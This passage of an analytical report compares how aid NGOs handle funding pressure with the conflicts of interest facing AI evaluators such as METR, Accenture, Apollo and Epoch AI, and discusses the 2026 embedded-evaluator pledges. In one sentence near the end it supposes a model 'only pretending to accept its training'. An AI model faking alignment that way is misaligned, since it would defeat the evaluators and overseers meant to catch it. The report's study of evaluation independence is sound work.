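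MSF does not have to comply with the rules because it takes no US government money, but it expects them to disrupt its partners and supply chains. It also cites the US government's estimate that compliance will cost service providers at least $340 million a year.

None of these refusals changed the policy, which depends on who is president. An organization that keeps refusing can therefore hope to regain its funding after an election. USAID awarded MSI's Zimbabwe programme $9 million in October 2023, under Biden, but fifteen months later MSI faced losing US funding again.

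### The closure of USAID

In 2025 many organizations that had accepted the US government's conditions lost its funding anyway. The administration issued stop-work orders to USAID's partners in late January and dissolved the agency later that year, moving most of what was left to the State Department. In an ongoing lawsuit over the mass termination of grants and contracts, the judge dismissed three claims and let 15 proceed, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

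The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, estimates that almost 50 million women and girls have been denied contraceptive care because of USAID's dismantling and the end of US family planning aid. IPPF surveyed its member associations in July 2025 and found that they had lost $87.2 million in funding for the years to 2029. They had cut 969 jobs, and 1,394 health sites had closed or failed to open (IPPF's *Nearly 9 Million Denied Essential Reproductive Healthcare* (2025)). These losses come from the US cuts in general and overlap with the $60 million that IPPF attributed to its refusal, so adding the two figures would count some losses twice.

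USAID's closure did far more damage to organizations that relied on it than any of the refusals above did to those that refused. An organization that relied on government grants as heavily as Save the Children's American charity did in 2003 could have lost more than half its budget in 2025, with little time to adjust. By contrast, MSF gave up less than 8 percent in 2016, and CARE had four years to prepare. MSI had half as much annual funding to lose in 2025 as it had given up each year by refusing in Trump's first term.

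NGOs may still have been right to take American money. An agency that received $60 million a year for twenty years ran $1.2 billion worth of programmes before the money stopped, none of which it would have run if it had refused the money on principle. The mistake would have been to treat the grant as permanent by taking on staff and clinics that the agency could not support for even a few months without it.

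### Do patients pay for an organization's principles?

When MSF turned down Pfizer's vaccine, the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, attacked its "convoluted reasoning" in *Say What?! Global Charity Rejects Free Vaccines*. The objection has some force. A lower price next year can't help a child who catches pneumonia this month, and MSF did not ask the parents of the children who would go without the vaccine whether they would accept the trade.

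Cone acknowledged that MSF's medical teams see the effects of pneumonia every day, but he argued that accepting the donation harms children too. If free doses for MSF help Pfizer keep its price high, children whom MSF never treats go unvaccinated because their governments can't afford the vaccine.

This is a good answer if refusing the vaccine helps bring the price down and MSF can buy enough for its own patients in the meantime. It doesn't justify refusing the European money, because European policy did not change, and MSF has to rely on private donors to keep patients from losing out. In Madagascar, women did lose care when MSI refused to sign. MSI's defence is that signing would have meant abandoning other women who needed abortions or information about them.

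An AI evaluator that refuses a company's money or terms could face the same objection. If the company then releases its model with less outside testing, the public bears the added risk, and the evaluator has to show that accepting would have been worse.

| Refusal | Sum | Share of budget or programme | Who bore the loss | What happened next | Did the refusal cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSF and the EU, 2016 | €56 million a year | Under 8 percent of MSF's income | Possibly patients in EU-funded projects, until private money replaced it | The Turkey deal continued | No policy change to explain |
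| MSF and Pfizer, 2016 | 1 million vaccine doses | Not in MSF's income | Children who would have received the doses | Pfizer cut its price for humanitarian groups | Possibly in part |
| CARE and food aid, 2007 | About $45 million a year | A quarter of all US monetization | CARE's programmes, though some farmers may have gained | Congress allowed more cash in 2014, but monetization continued | Probably a small part |
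| MSF and the tsunami, 2004–05 | €110 million received, €25 million needed | About three-quarters was surplus | Almost nobody | Most donors let MSF use the money elsewhere | Yes |
| Brazil and the pledge, 2005 | $40 million | The rest of a five-year grant | Brazil's AIDS programme | USAID extended the pledge to American groups | No |
| MSI, 2017–21 | About $30 million a year | Madagascar team fell by 74 percent | Women in Madagascar, Uganda and Nepal, among others | Biden lifted the policy in 2021 | No, the presidency changed |
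| MSI, 2025 | $14–15 million | Half its yearly loss in Trump's first term | Up to 2.6 million people, by MSI's estimate | A broader policy followed in 2026 | No |
| IPPF, 2025 | More than $60 million | Overlaps with $87.2 million in wider US cuts | Clients and staff of its member associations | A broader policy followed in 2026 | No |

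## Do studies across many organizations show that funding changes behaviour?

The cases described so far became public because somebody leaked emails, a journalist asked questions or an organization announced what it had refused. Few people write about a charity that takes a grant and behaves as before. Studies that compare hundreds of organizations include such charities, so they are a better guide to how often money changes behaviour. But most rely on crude measures, such as whether a nonprofit lobbied at all, and would miss smaller changes such as a deleted chapter.

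### Government money and political activity

A nonprofit that needs government money might stay out of politics to avoid losing it. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) tested whether this happens in two groups of American nonprofits whose main work is not political.

In 1998, leaders of a national sample of 1,236 religious congregations answered a survey. About 3 percent of the congregations received government money for social services. Of these, 59 percent had taken part in at least one of eight political activities, such as lobbying or registering voters, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

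A congregation that likes being involved in public life may both apply for grants and go on marches. The study therefore controlled for size, religious tradition, racial composition and a scale of community involvement. All eight associations with government funding remained positive, and four were statistically significant. The largest was for demonstrations, where government-funded congregations had about 3.6 times the odds of taking part. If 9 percent of unfunded congregations join a demonstration, about 26 percent of otherwise similar funded ones would.

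The other group was a panel of nonprofits in Minneapolis-St. Paul, which started with 229 organizations in 1980 and had 156 left by 1994. The researchers could check whether government money in one period predicted lobbying in the next. Between 1980 and 1984, 35 percent of the funded organizations lobbied, compared with 13 percent of the others. With controls, three of the 12 estimates of this relationship for the whole period were positive and statistically significant, and the other nine were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lobbying might have brought in the money instead, but only five of 24 tests showed this.

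Still, fear of losing money was common. Chaves and colleagues cite a 2000 survey in which 68 percent of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that a government grant barred them from lobbying. Two factors may have offset this fear. Nonprofits with government funding have budgets to defend, and governments often depend on a few local nonprofits to deliver services, which makes those nonprofits harder to punish.

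The study counts political acts without recording their content, so a homeless shelter that lobbies for a bigger housing budget counts the same as one that attacks the housing minister. Most of the congregations also had little government money to lose, since only seven received more than 10 percent of their income from government. In Minneapolis-St. Paul, 15 to 20 percent of the nonprofits got over two-thirds of their revenue from government. The researchers found no consistent sign that heavy dependence had a different effect, but acknowledge that they may have had too few such organizations to detect one.

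The result is only weakly reassuring about AI evaluators. American nonprofits may have stayed politically active partly because lobbying the government can win them larger grants. An evaluator hired by a company to assess its model lacks that incentive, because criticizing the model gives the company no reason to pay the evaluator more.

Later research mostly agrees with Chaves and colleagues. *Fear the Government?* (2016) pooled 218 estimates from 38 studies and found a slight positive association between government funding and advocacy. A larger 2018 review pooled 559 estimates from 46 studies and found that private donations and foundation grants were also associated with more advocacy (summarized in Hung and Lu, *Meta-Analysis for Nonprofit Research*, 2023). Perhaps any kind of funding increases advocacy because it pays for staff who have time to lobby.

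The evidence from Europe is more mixed. *Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026) compares surveys of national voluntary organizations in Norway from 1983 (1,120 responses) and 2013 (933 responses). In both years, organizations that got a larger share of their budgets from public money were more likely to be in regular contact with central government. The link between contact and the *amount* of public money was stronger in 2013. However, the response rate fell from 68 to 28 percent, and regular contact with a ministry may be about the next grant.

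Among NGOs in the European Union's lobbying register, however, those that get a larger share of their budgets from governments spend less on lobbying. There is also evidence that dependence changes an organization's tactics. Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues note earlier findings that nonprofits with more public funding favour cooperative advocacy, such as private meetings, over public confrontation. If so, an organization could become milder without any drop in its count of political activities. For example, Save the Children UK would have looked just as active in 2003 if it had replaced a statement about coalition troops with one about looted hospitals.

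### Where aid agencies work

A funder may also influence where an organization works. Koch, Dreher and colleagues (2009), in *Keeping a Low Profile*, analysed how 61 large international NGOs spread their aid across countries. The NGOs were more active in needier countries, but they also tended to go where the governments that funded them sent official aid, and where other NGOs already worked. The data did not support the view that NGOs complement official aid by working in badly governed countries, where governments find it hard to operate.

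Governments steering their grantees could produce this pattern, but it has other possible causes. Governments and NGOs both respond to disasters such as earthquakes, and both need airports and reasonable safety. Corporate aid also tends to follow the home government's aid, although companies do not rely on aid ministries for grants. News coverage and historical ties between countries could explain some of the overlap.

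Büthe, Major and de Mello e Souza (2012), in *The Politics of Private Foreign Aid*, studied only privately raised money, using detailed financial records from most of the major American humanitarian and development NGOs. They found that recipients' need had the most influence on where this money went, and found no support for the claim that NGOs systematically put their own organizational interests first.

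The two studies cover different NGOs and use different methods, and Koch and colleagues also found that need mattered, so the studies don't establish that NGOs follow need when they are free to choose and follow governments when they are not. A better test would compare where the *same* NGO spends its private and its government money in the same year, because its mission, staff and local contacts would be the same for both.

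### Does diversification protect an organization?

Funders and boards often advise nonprofits to diversify their income. In 2019, two teams pooled the results of many earlier studies in meta-analyses and reached different conclusions about whether diversification helps. Two other studies looked at difficult conditions. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* covers organizations that respond to emergencies, and Choi's *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* compares ordinary years with the 2008 recession.

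| Study | Sample | Result for more diversified organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Hung and Hager | 296 estimates from 40 studies | Slightly better financial health |
| Lu, Lin and Wang | 258 estimates from 23 studies | Slightly lower financial capacity, no difference in vulnerability |
| *Revenue composition and financial health* | 11,335 emergency nonprofits, 2003–2020 | Worse financial health |
| Choi | Panel of nonprofits, 2004–2012 | Steadier revenue in normal times, with less benefit in the recession |

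Researchers disagree partly because they define financial health differently. In an article for Nonprofit Quarterly, Hung and Hager list revenue growth, volatility, assets, operating margin and survival among the measures in use. They judge the arguments for and against diversification "about even". A new source of income can replace one that ends, but it also brings applications to write, reports to file and perhaps software to buy. An evaluator with ten staff could easily need one of them just for grant administration.

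A meta-analysis of 25 studies, which Hung and Lu also summarize, found that commercial income crowds out donations. This could be a problem for evaluators that sell services to companies and also seek foundation support. Government grants had a small positive correlation with private donations across 60 studies, so they do not seem to deter donors in general.

These studies are a poor guide to funding independence, because researchers usually measure diversification by *type* of income. By that measure, MSF's income is highly concentrated, with a Herfindahl index of about 0.74, because most of it comes from individuals. An evaluator that gets a third of its money from one foundation, a third from one ministry and a third from one AI company would score 0.33 and look much more diversified. Yet the evaluator would have to lay people off if it lost any one of its funders, a risk MSF doesn't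 face with any single donor.

The results also cover only finances, not conduct. An organization might accept slightly worse finances so that it is free to offend any one funder, and none of these studies can show whether it gains that freedom.

### What NGO leaders say they do

Organizations have other ways to deal with demanding donors. Mitchell (2014), in *Strategic Responses to Resource Dependence Among Transnational NGOs*, interviewed leaders of large NGOs registered in the United States about how they protect their autonomy. Some strategies, such as compromising and aligning their work with the donor's wishes, give the donor at least part of what it wants. Others, such as choosing donors selectively, specializing, and educating donors about what is needed, can change what the donor asks for. Mitchell concluded that NGOs can resist outside control and sometimes influence their donors'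 preferences.

This fits the idea that dependence can be mutual, but the evidence comes from NGO leaders, who have reputations to protect. A leader who says "we educate our donors" may be describing a meeting in which the donor remembers setting the terms. Interviews also leave out NGOs that resisted and then closed. *Transnational NGOs*, Mitchell's (2011) doctoral dissertation, drew on more than 200 hours of interviews with the leaders of 152 organizations, but a large sample does not solve either problem.

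In *Testing the Strategic Response Model to Show Joint Effect of Resource Dependency*, AbouAssi and Tschirhart got closer to behaviour by studying how 49 Lebanese environmental NGOs responded to actual demands from foreign government donors. They considered each NGO's dependence on a donor together with how central it was in that donor's network. An NGO that many others rely on for contacts may be able to refuse a demand that an isolated NGO with the same budget could not safely refuse.

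### Industry-sponsored drug trials

Medical research is a much closer parallel to AI evaluation than these NGOs are, because drug and device companies pay for many of the studies that test their products, while none of the NGOs had the job of judging its funder's product. Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed dozens of papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had no industry sponsorship. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence.

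Sponsored studies were more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked and to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The risk ratio was about 1.3 for both, which means that each result was about 1.3 times as likely in sponsored studies. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a product, a ratio of 1.3 means that 65 out of 100 sponsored studies do. That is 15 more favourable results than independent funding would have produced, or nearly a quarter of the 65.

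Some of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to spend their money on products they already expect to work, whereas a public funder might test one that is less likely to succeed. The usual measures of study quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the difference. But a company can still bias a careful trial by comparing its drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a good one.

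An AI company could do something similar by choosing the benchmark, or by giving the evaluator too little time to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. The evaluator could then report every number honestly and still leave readers with too favourable a picture. Checking the evaluator's calculations would not reveal this, so readers also need to know who chose the tests.

### The selection problem

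Most of these comparisons share a weakness. Funders choose whom to support and organizations choose where to apply, so funded and unfunded organizations differ before any money is given.

Suppose there are 100 AI evaluators. Fifty think current models are fairly safe and write harsh reports 20 percent of the time. The other fifty are more worried and write harsh reports 60 percent of the time. A company hires 40 evaluators from the first group and 10 from the second. The evaluators it hired will write harsh reports 28 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those it did not hire, even though the money did not change any of the reports.

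Selection can also hide a real effect. Governments may prefer to fund nonprofits that are already active in public life. If the money then made those nonprofits a little less active, they could still look as active as unfunded ones. Controlling for community involvement cut Chaves and colleagues' estimates for congregations by a quarter on average, but any difference that the involvement scale did not measure would still distort the result.

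Harsh findings are missing from the evaluators' reports under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If money changes what evaluators write, a secure contract and a guaranteed right to publish should help. If the company hires evaluators who are already lenient, those protections would achieve very little, and somebody else has to choose the evaluator.

The cleanest way to separate the two is to assign funding at random. A field experiment in India did this with environmental auditors' pay. Where that is impossible, researchers can use a grant-maker's scoring system, as long as the grant-maker sticks to its cutoff. If a foundation funds every application that scores at least 70 out of 100, the applicants that scored 69 and 71 should be much alike, so a later difference in what they publish probably comes from the grant.

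A sudden loss of funding can also help researchers test whether funding changes behaviour. The closure of USAID in 2025 hit organizations across many fields at once, and their dependence on its money varied widely. Researchers could rank NGOs by the share of their 2024 income that came from USAID, then compare how often each criticized American policy before and after the closure. They should measure critical statements as a share of everything an NGO published, because an NGO that has lost half its staff will publish less of everything.

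If the most dependent NGOs became the most outspoken after losing their grants, the money may have been keeping them quiet. But they would also have had the most to complain about. Some might stay quiet in the hope that a later administration would restore their grants, so even a shock this large would not give a completely clear answer.

The greatest obstacle to measuring how funding affects AI evaluators is the small number of evaluations. Suppose that being paid by AI companies lowered the share of harsh reports from 50 to 40 percent. Even if funding were assigned at random, a study would need about 385 evaluations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual level of significance. The 75 public system cards described earlier cite only about 166 outside evaluations. If these were split evenly between the two kinds of funding, a study could reliably detect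 only a drop of 20 percentage points or more.

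## How do AI evaluators guard against conflicts of interest?

Fees are the obvious source of an evaluator's conflicts of interest, but shares, free services, friendships and the hope of a job can also create them. These conflicts became more pressing in September 2026, when AI companies began inviting evaluators to work inside their offices.

### The September 2026 pledges

Anthropic made the first pledge on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked AI companies to slow down and committed his own to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei suggested METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's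 staff. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) slightly overstates the commitment, which is voluntary and which Anthropic can end.

Within two days, leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI also committed to hosting embedded evaluators that month, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

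On September 29 the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

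A promise to use independent evaluators means little without a definition of independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial arrangements vary widely, and some evaluators would struggle to meet a strict version of this definition.

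### METR's free tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies and has become stricter about donations from their employees. In 2025 it was still open to these donations, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* gives the current rule, which excludes all donations from AI company employees.

The old limit was loose enough that about $35 million of METR's $71 million in new commitments could have come from people whose employers METR assesses. Excluding senior staff kept out the donors who could most easily retaliate by cutting off METR's access. But an ordinary engineer with $20 million in company shares also has a strong reason to dislike a damaging report.

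METR's new rule could still allow some donations from people with conflicts of interest. As worded, it covers employees, so outside investors and people who left Anthropic last year with valuable shares could apparently donate. METR may turn such donors down in practice. But METR recommends giving through every.org, a platform that combines donations into batches before passing them on, so enforcement probably depends partly on donors' honesty.

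Under its conflict of interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in its reports on the company concerned. Readers then know to be careful, but they don't know how much to discount a finding. If METR discloses that an evaluator has a close friend at Anthropic, for example, outside readers can't work out whether an evaluator without that friendship would have written a harsher report.

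The largest benefit METR still gets from companies is free tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI models process, and companies usually charge by the token. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access and tokens, which it uses for engineering and general research as well as evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, though Gyges is sure it never would.

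METR could address part of this problem by buying tokens for released models at the public price rather than accepting them for free. Its donors would bear the cost. MSF takes this approach with medicines when it refuses free products and negotiates prices instead. But only the developer can sell access to an unreleased model, so METR would still depend on the companies' permission to test those models.

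### Accenture's fees and its Claude business

On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as their developers intended, and test safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

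Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, more than five times what METR raised in six months. The money is for "building capacity", so Accenture may not receive all of Anthropic's $1 billion as fees.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better and that it was paying because neither existed yet. The company also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

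The lack of a pooled fund explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator, but not why it chose a business partner, Accenture. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier deal, the two companies formed a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's reason for the choice is that Accenture understands how businesses use AI. A heavy user also has an interest in finding faults before they affect its own work.

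Accenture also helps other businesses adopt Claude, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could cost it consulting sales as well as evaluation fees. Even if an independent fund paid those fees, Accenture would still have a reason to want Claude to look safe.

Accenture is so large that it could easily survive losing Anthropic. But Save the Children's dealings with EDF showed that a sum can hardly matter to an organization and still matter a great deal to one of its teams. The Accenture staff who sell Claude projects would have the most to lose from a damaging report, so readers would need to know whether those staff could influence the report.

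Apollo Research, another evaluator that charges for its work, has published rules to limit such conflicts. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

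Charging market price is a sensible rule because an unusually high fee can be a disguised gift, and an unusually low one can be a way for the evaluator to keep its access. But no rule about a single contract controls who gets the next one, so a company can pay Apollo in full for a harsh report and then hire a different evaluator next time.

Apollo's ban on other grants and investments does not clearly cover an arrangement like Accenture's, because training staff on Claude and selling Claude projects are ordinary business. To avoid this conflict, an evaluator would also have to refuse commercial partnerships with the companies it tests.

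### Epoch AI's clients and shares

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, takes both donations and paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists each donor of $70,000 or more, usually with the amount. Outsiders can therefore examine its funding much more closely than METR's.

Epoch relies heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which supplied roughly 96 percent of the money from listed donations with stated amounts. Its grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026, while the other donations total about $2.2 million. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, is about 0.91 for these donations, which is equivalent to having 1.1 equal funders.

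The calculation somewhat overstates Epoch's dependence because it leaves out small donors, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and all contract income. Epoch has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for government bodies and investment firms. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors do not subsidize its clients. Paid work could make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient, but it would also make Epoch more dependent on companies whose models it tests.

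A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch built to test AI models, showed the risks of this approach. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but Epoch did not disclose this publicly until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on it. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying or that it could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its agreement with OpenAI had restricted what it could disclose, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

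OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch withheld some from OpenAI as a check. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of the problems its developer has seen but only 40 percent of 50 equally hard problems the developer has not seen. Chance would seldom produce a gap this wide, so Epoch would have good reason to suspect that the developer had an unfair advantage. This check can work even if nobody knows how the developer used the problems. It does not help the contributors, who might have refused to take part if they had known who was paying.

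Epoch now lists OpenAI's role in developing FrontierMath and promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When it chooses clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It still works with OpenAI, and its list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for the company. That year Epoch also tested a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath, so Google DeepMind has its own reason to care which problems OpenAI has seen.

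Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that they would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is somewhat reasonable, since an AI boom would probably raise both the demand for Epoch's research and the salaries it has to pay. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, and no single benchmark result is likely to change the portfolio's value much.

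Still, Epoch's income from these shares depends on the success of the industry it measures. Its funders page does not name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Epoch owns shares in one whose model it has just tested. Epoch could easily fix this by publishing the list, or by excluding AI developers from its holdings and keeping the chip makers.

| Evaluator | Payment from AI companies | Other ties to them | What a harsh report could put at risk |
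|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free tokens from five companies, and friendships with their staff | Access to unreleased models and internal information |
| Accenture | Fees from Anthropic | Large customer, with a consulting business built around Claude | Fees and consulting sales |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | No other grants or investments from companies it evaluates | The next contract |
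| Epoch AI | Fees from several companies | Shares in AI and semiconductor companies | The next contract and, slightly, the value of its shares |

### Proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set a common minimum standard, AEF-1, which lists the conditions an evaluation should meet to count as independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent.

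Bak-Coleman illustrates his objections with an imaginary family. A brother and sister start an AI company with money from their father. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and future evaluations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one.

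According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard is also lenient about family, friends and colleagues. The Forum could close most of these gaps with a few more rules, such as requiring evaluators to report any job talks with a company and step aside from work involving that company, or extending the ban on financial interests to spouses and siblings.

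Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose when a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI, for example, might be too hard on Anthropic, and a reader who assumes that conflicts always make reports too lenient would trust its report too much.

AEF-1 also allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This is harder to fix, since the donors have the information and may not want to share it. An evaluator could refuse money from anyone who won't disclose their holdings, but it would lose some donors who just want privacy.

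A company decides which evaluators to invite back, so it can use future access as leverage over them. A standard that binds only evaluators could not prevent this, however well designed. Preventing it would require a rule that binds the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes market-wide reforms. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

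Cooling-off periods would be a burden in such a small field. An evaluation organization that hires an engineer from Anthropic can assign her to other companies' models for a year. Reassignment wouldn't help an employee who wants to leave for an AI company, and she would have to wait before earning a much larger salary. Some researchers might avoid evaluation and go straight to a company, which would make it even harder for METR to compete for staff.

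*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Without such a body, evaluators largely police themselves, much as the Accord lets AI companies do.

The people who write these standards often have a stake in them. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo and Epoch, who know the practical problems well but whose employers might have to follow the standards. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, foundations and people who move between jobs. These ties are a good reason to have people from outside the field review the standards, though they do not make the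 standards wrong.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges thinks METR fails as a check on Anthropic for reasons that a ban on company money can't fix, mainly personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to withdraw, and that under the same standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

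This objection is serious because friendship can make an evaluator reluctant to publish something embarrassing and is much harder to measure than a grant. METR's disclosure confirms that the ties exist, although it doesn't show that anyone on a particular assessment has lived with or dated someone at Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The firm could at least establish which ties involve the people who write or approve the reports.

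METR's size is another problem. It has about 35 employees, by the figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. Six METR employees got access to Anthropic's internal tools in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Even if Anthropic had only 3,000 employees, the six would amount to one evaluator for every 500 employees. They could examine a few important decisions closely, as financial auditors do when they sample transactions, but they could not monitor the whole company.

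Gyges also traces some of METR's money to Coefficient Giving. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and Coefficient had funded that programme. This grant would be about 14 percent of METR's $71 million, if it was included in that total. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. The connection matters because Coefficient's main funders were early investors in Anthropic, but it is indirect, and METR has many other donors.

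Other critics object to evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. An evaluator with ties to this community might go easy on Anthropic because its staff have friends there, or it might exaggerate the dangers of AI because the people around them are so worried about those dangers. A conflict of interest policy that covers only money would not address either bias.

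The best reply to Gyges is what METR published after it gained inside access to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it put this disagreement at the top of its summary. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic could have left the disagreement out or buried it.

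This is good evidence that METR's social ties don't prevent it from contradicting Anthropic in public. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if it found something that could stop a release, since its main conclusion here was favourable. Readers also have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

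A second reply is that an outside auditor from an accounting firm would have fewer personal ties to people at Anthropic, but might not notice when a model was only pretending to accept its training.

Using evaluators with different conflicts of interest would make them less likely to miss the same problems. Accenture has the commercial ties that METR avoids, and it may have fewer friendships of the kind METR has. Suppose each would miss a serious problem 30 percent of the time. If they miss problems for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same one 9 percent of the time. If they always miss them for the same reason, that figure is 30 percent and the second evaluator adds nothing. The real figure is probably between the two, because Anthropic chose both evaluators and either could lose its access.

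Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. Amodei partly conceded this in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in legislation. A law could stop a company from ending outside scrutiny altogether, but if the company could still choose its evaluator, it could replace METR with one less likely to disagree.

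## What does an evaluator still owe a company that pays it nothing?

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it can study the company's unreleased models only if Anthropic gives it access, and in return it accepts limits on what it may publish. Refusing money does not remove this dependence. Humanitarian organizations know the problem well, because a government can bar an aid agency it has never funded.

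### Expulsions from Ethiopia and Darfur

During the Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s, the country's military government moved hundreds of thousands of people from the north to the south, many of them by force. MSF's French section, which was working in the north, accused the government of using food aid to lure people into the transports. In December 1985 the government expelled the section.

MSF lost access to its patients, while most of the agencies that had stayed quiet could keep working. Their silence also did harm, since the food they handed out helped the government gather people for resettlement. Western donors protested against the resettlement, and Ethiopia suspended it early in 1986 but later resumed it. MSF's accusations probably contributed to the protests, but Western governments already had reasons to criticize a Soviet ally.

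An organization can lose access without speaking out. In March 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, over crimes in Darfur. Sudan immediately expelled 13 international aid organizations, including Oxfam, CARE, the French and Dutch sections of MSF, and the British and American Save the Children charities. It accused them of passing evidence to the court, which they denied. MSF had a policy of not cooperating with the court, partly to protect its access.

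Funding made no visible difference to which aid groups Sudan expelled from Darfur. Sudan expelled MSF, which relied mostly on private donations, along with charities that took large American government grants. An AI company could similarly deny an evaluator access over a leak it suspected but could not prove, regardless of who funded the evaluator.

### Israel's registration rules

In March 2025 Israel told international aid groups working in Gaza and the West Bank to register again under new rules. The groups had to hand over lists of their staff, including Palestinian employees, and Israel could refuse to register a group for what it had said or supported, such as a boycott of Israel or foreign legal cases against Israeli soldiers.

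At the end of the year, Israel announced that 37 groups, including MSF, had not met the requirements and would lose their licences. It gave them until March 1, 2026 to stop work. Israel argued that it needed the lists to keep members of armed groups out of aid organizations. MSF feared for its employees in a war that had already killed hundreds of aid workers. In January 2026 it offered to share some names under certain conditions, then withdrew the offer because it had not received the assurances it wanted.

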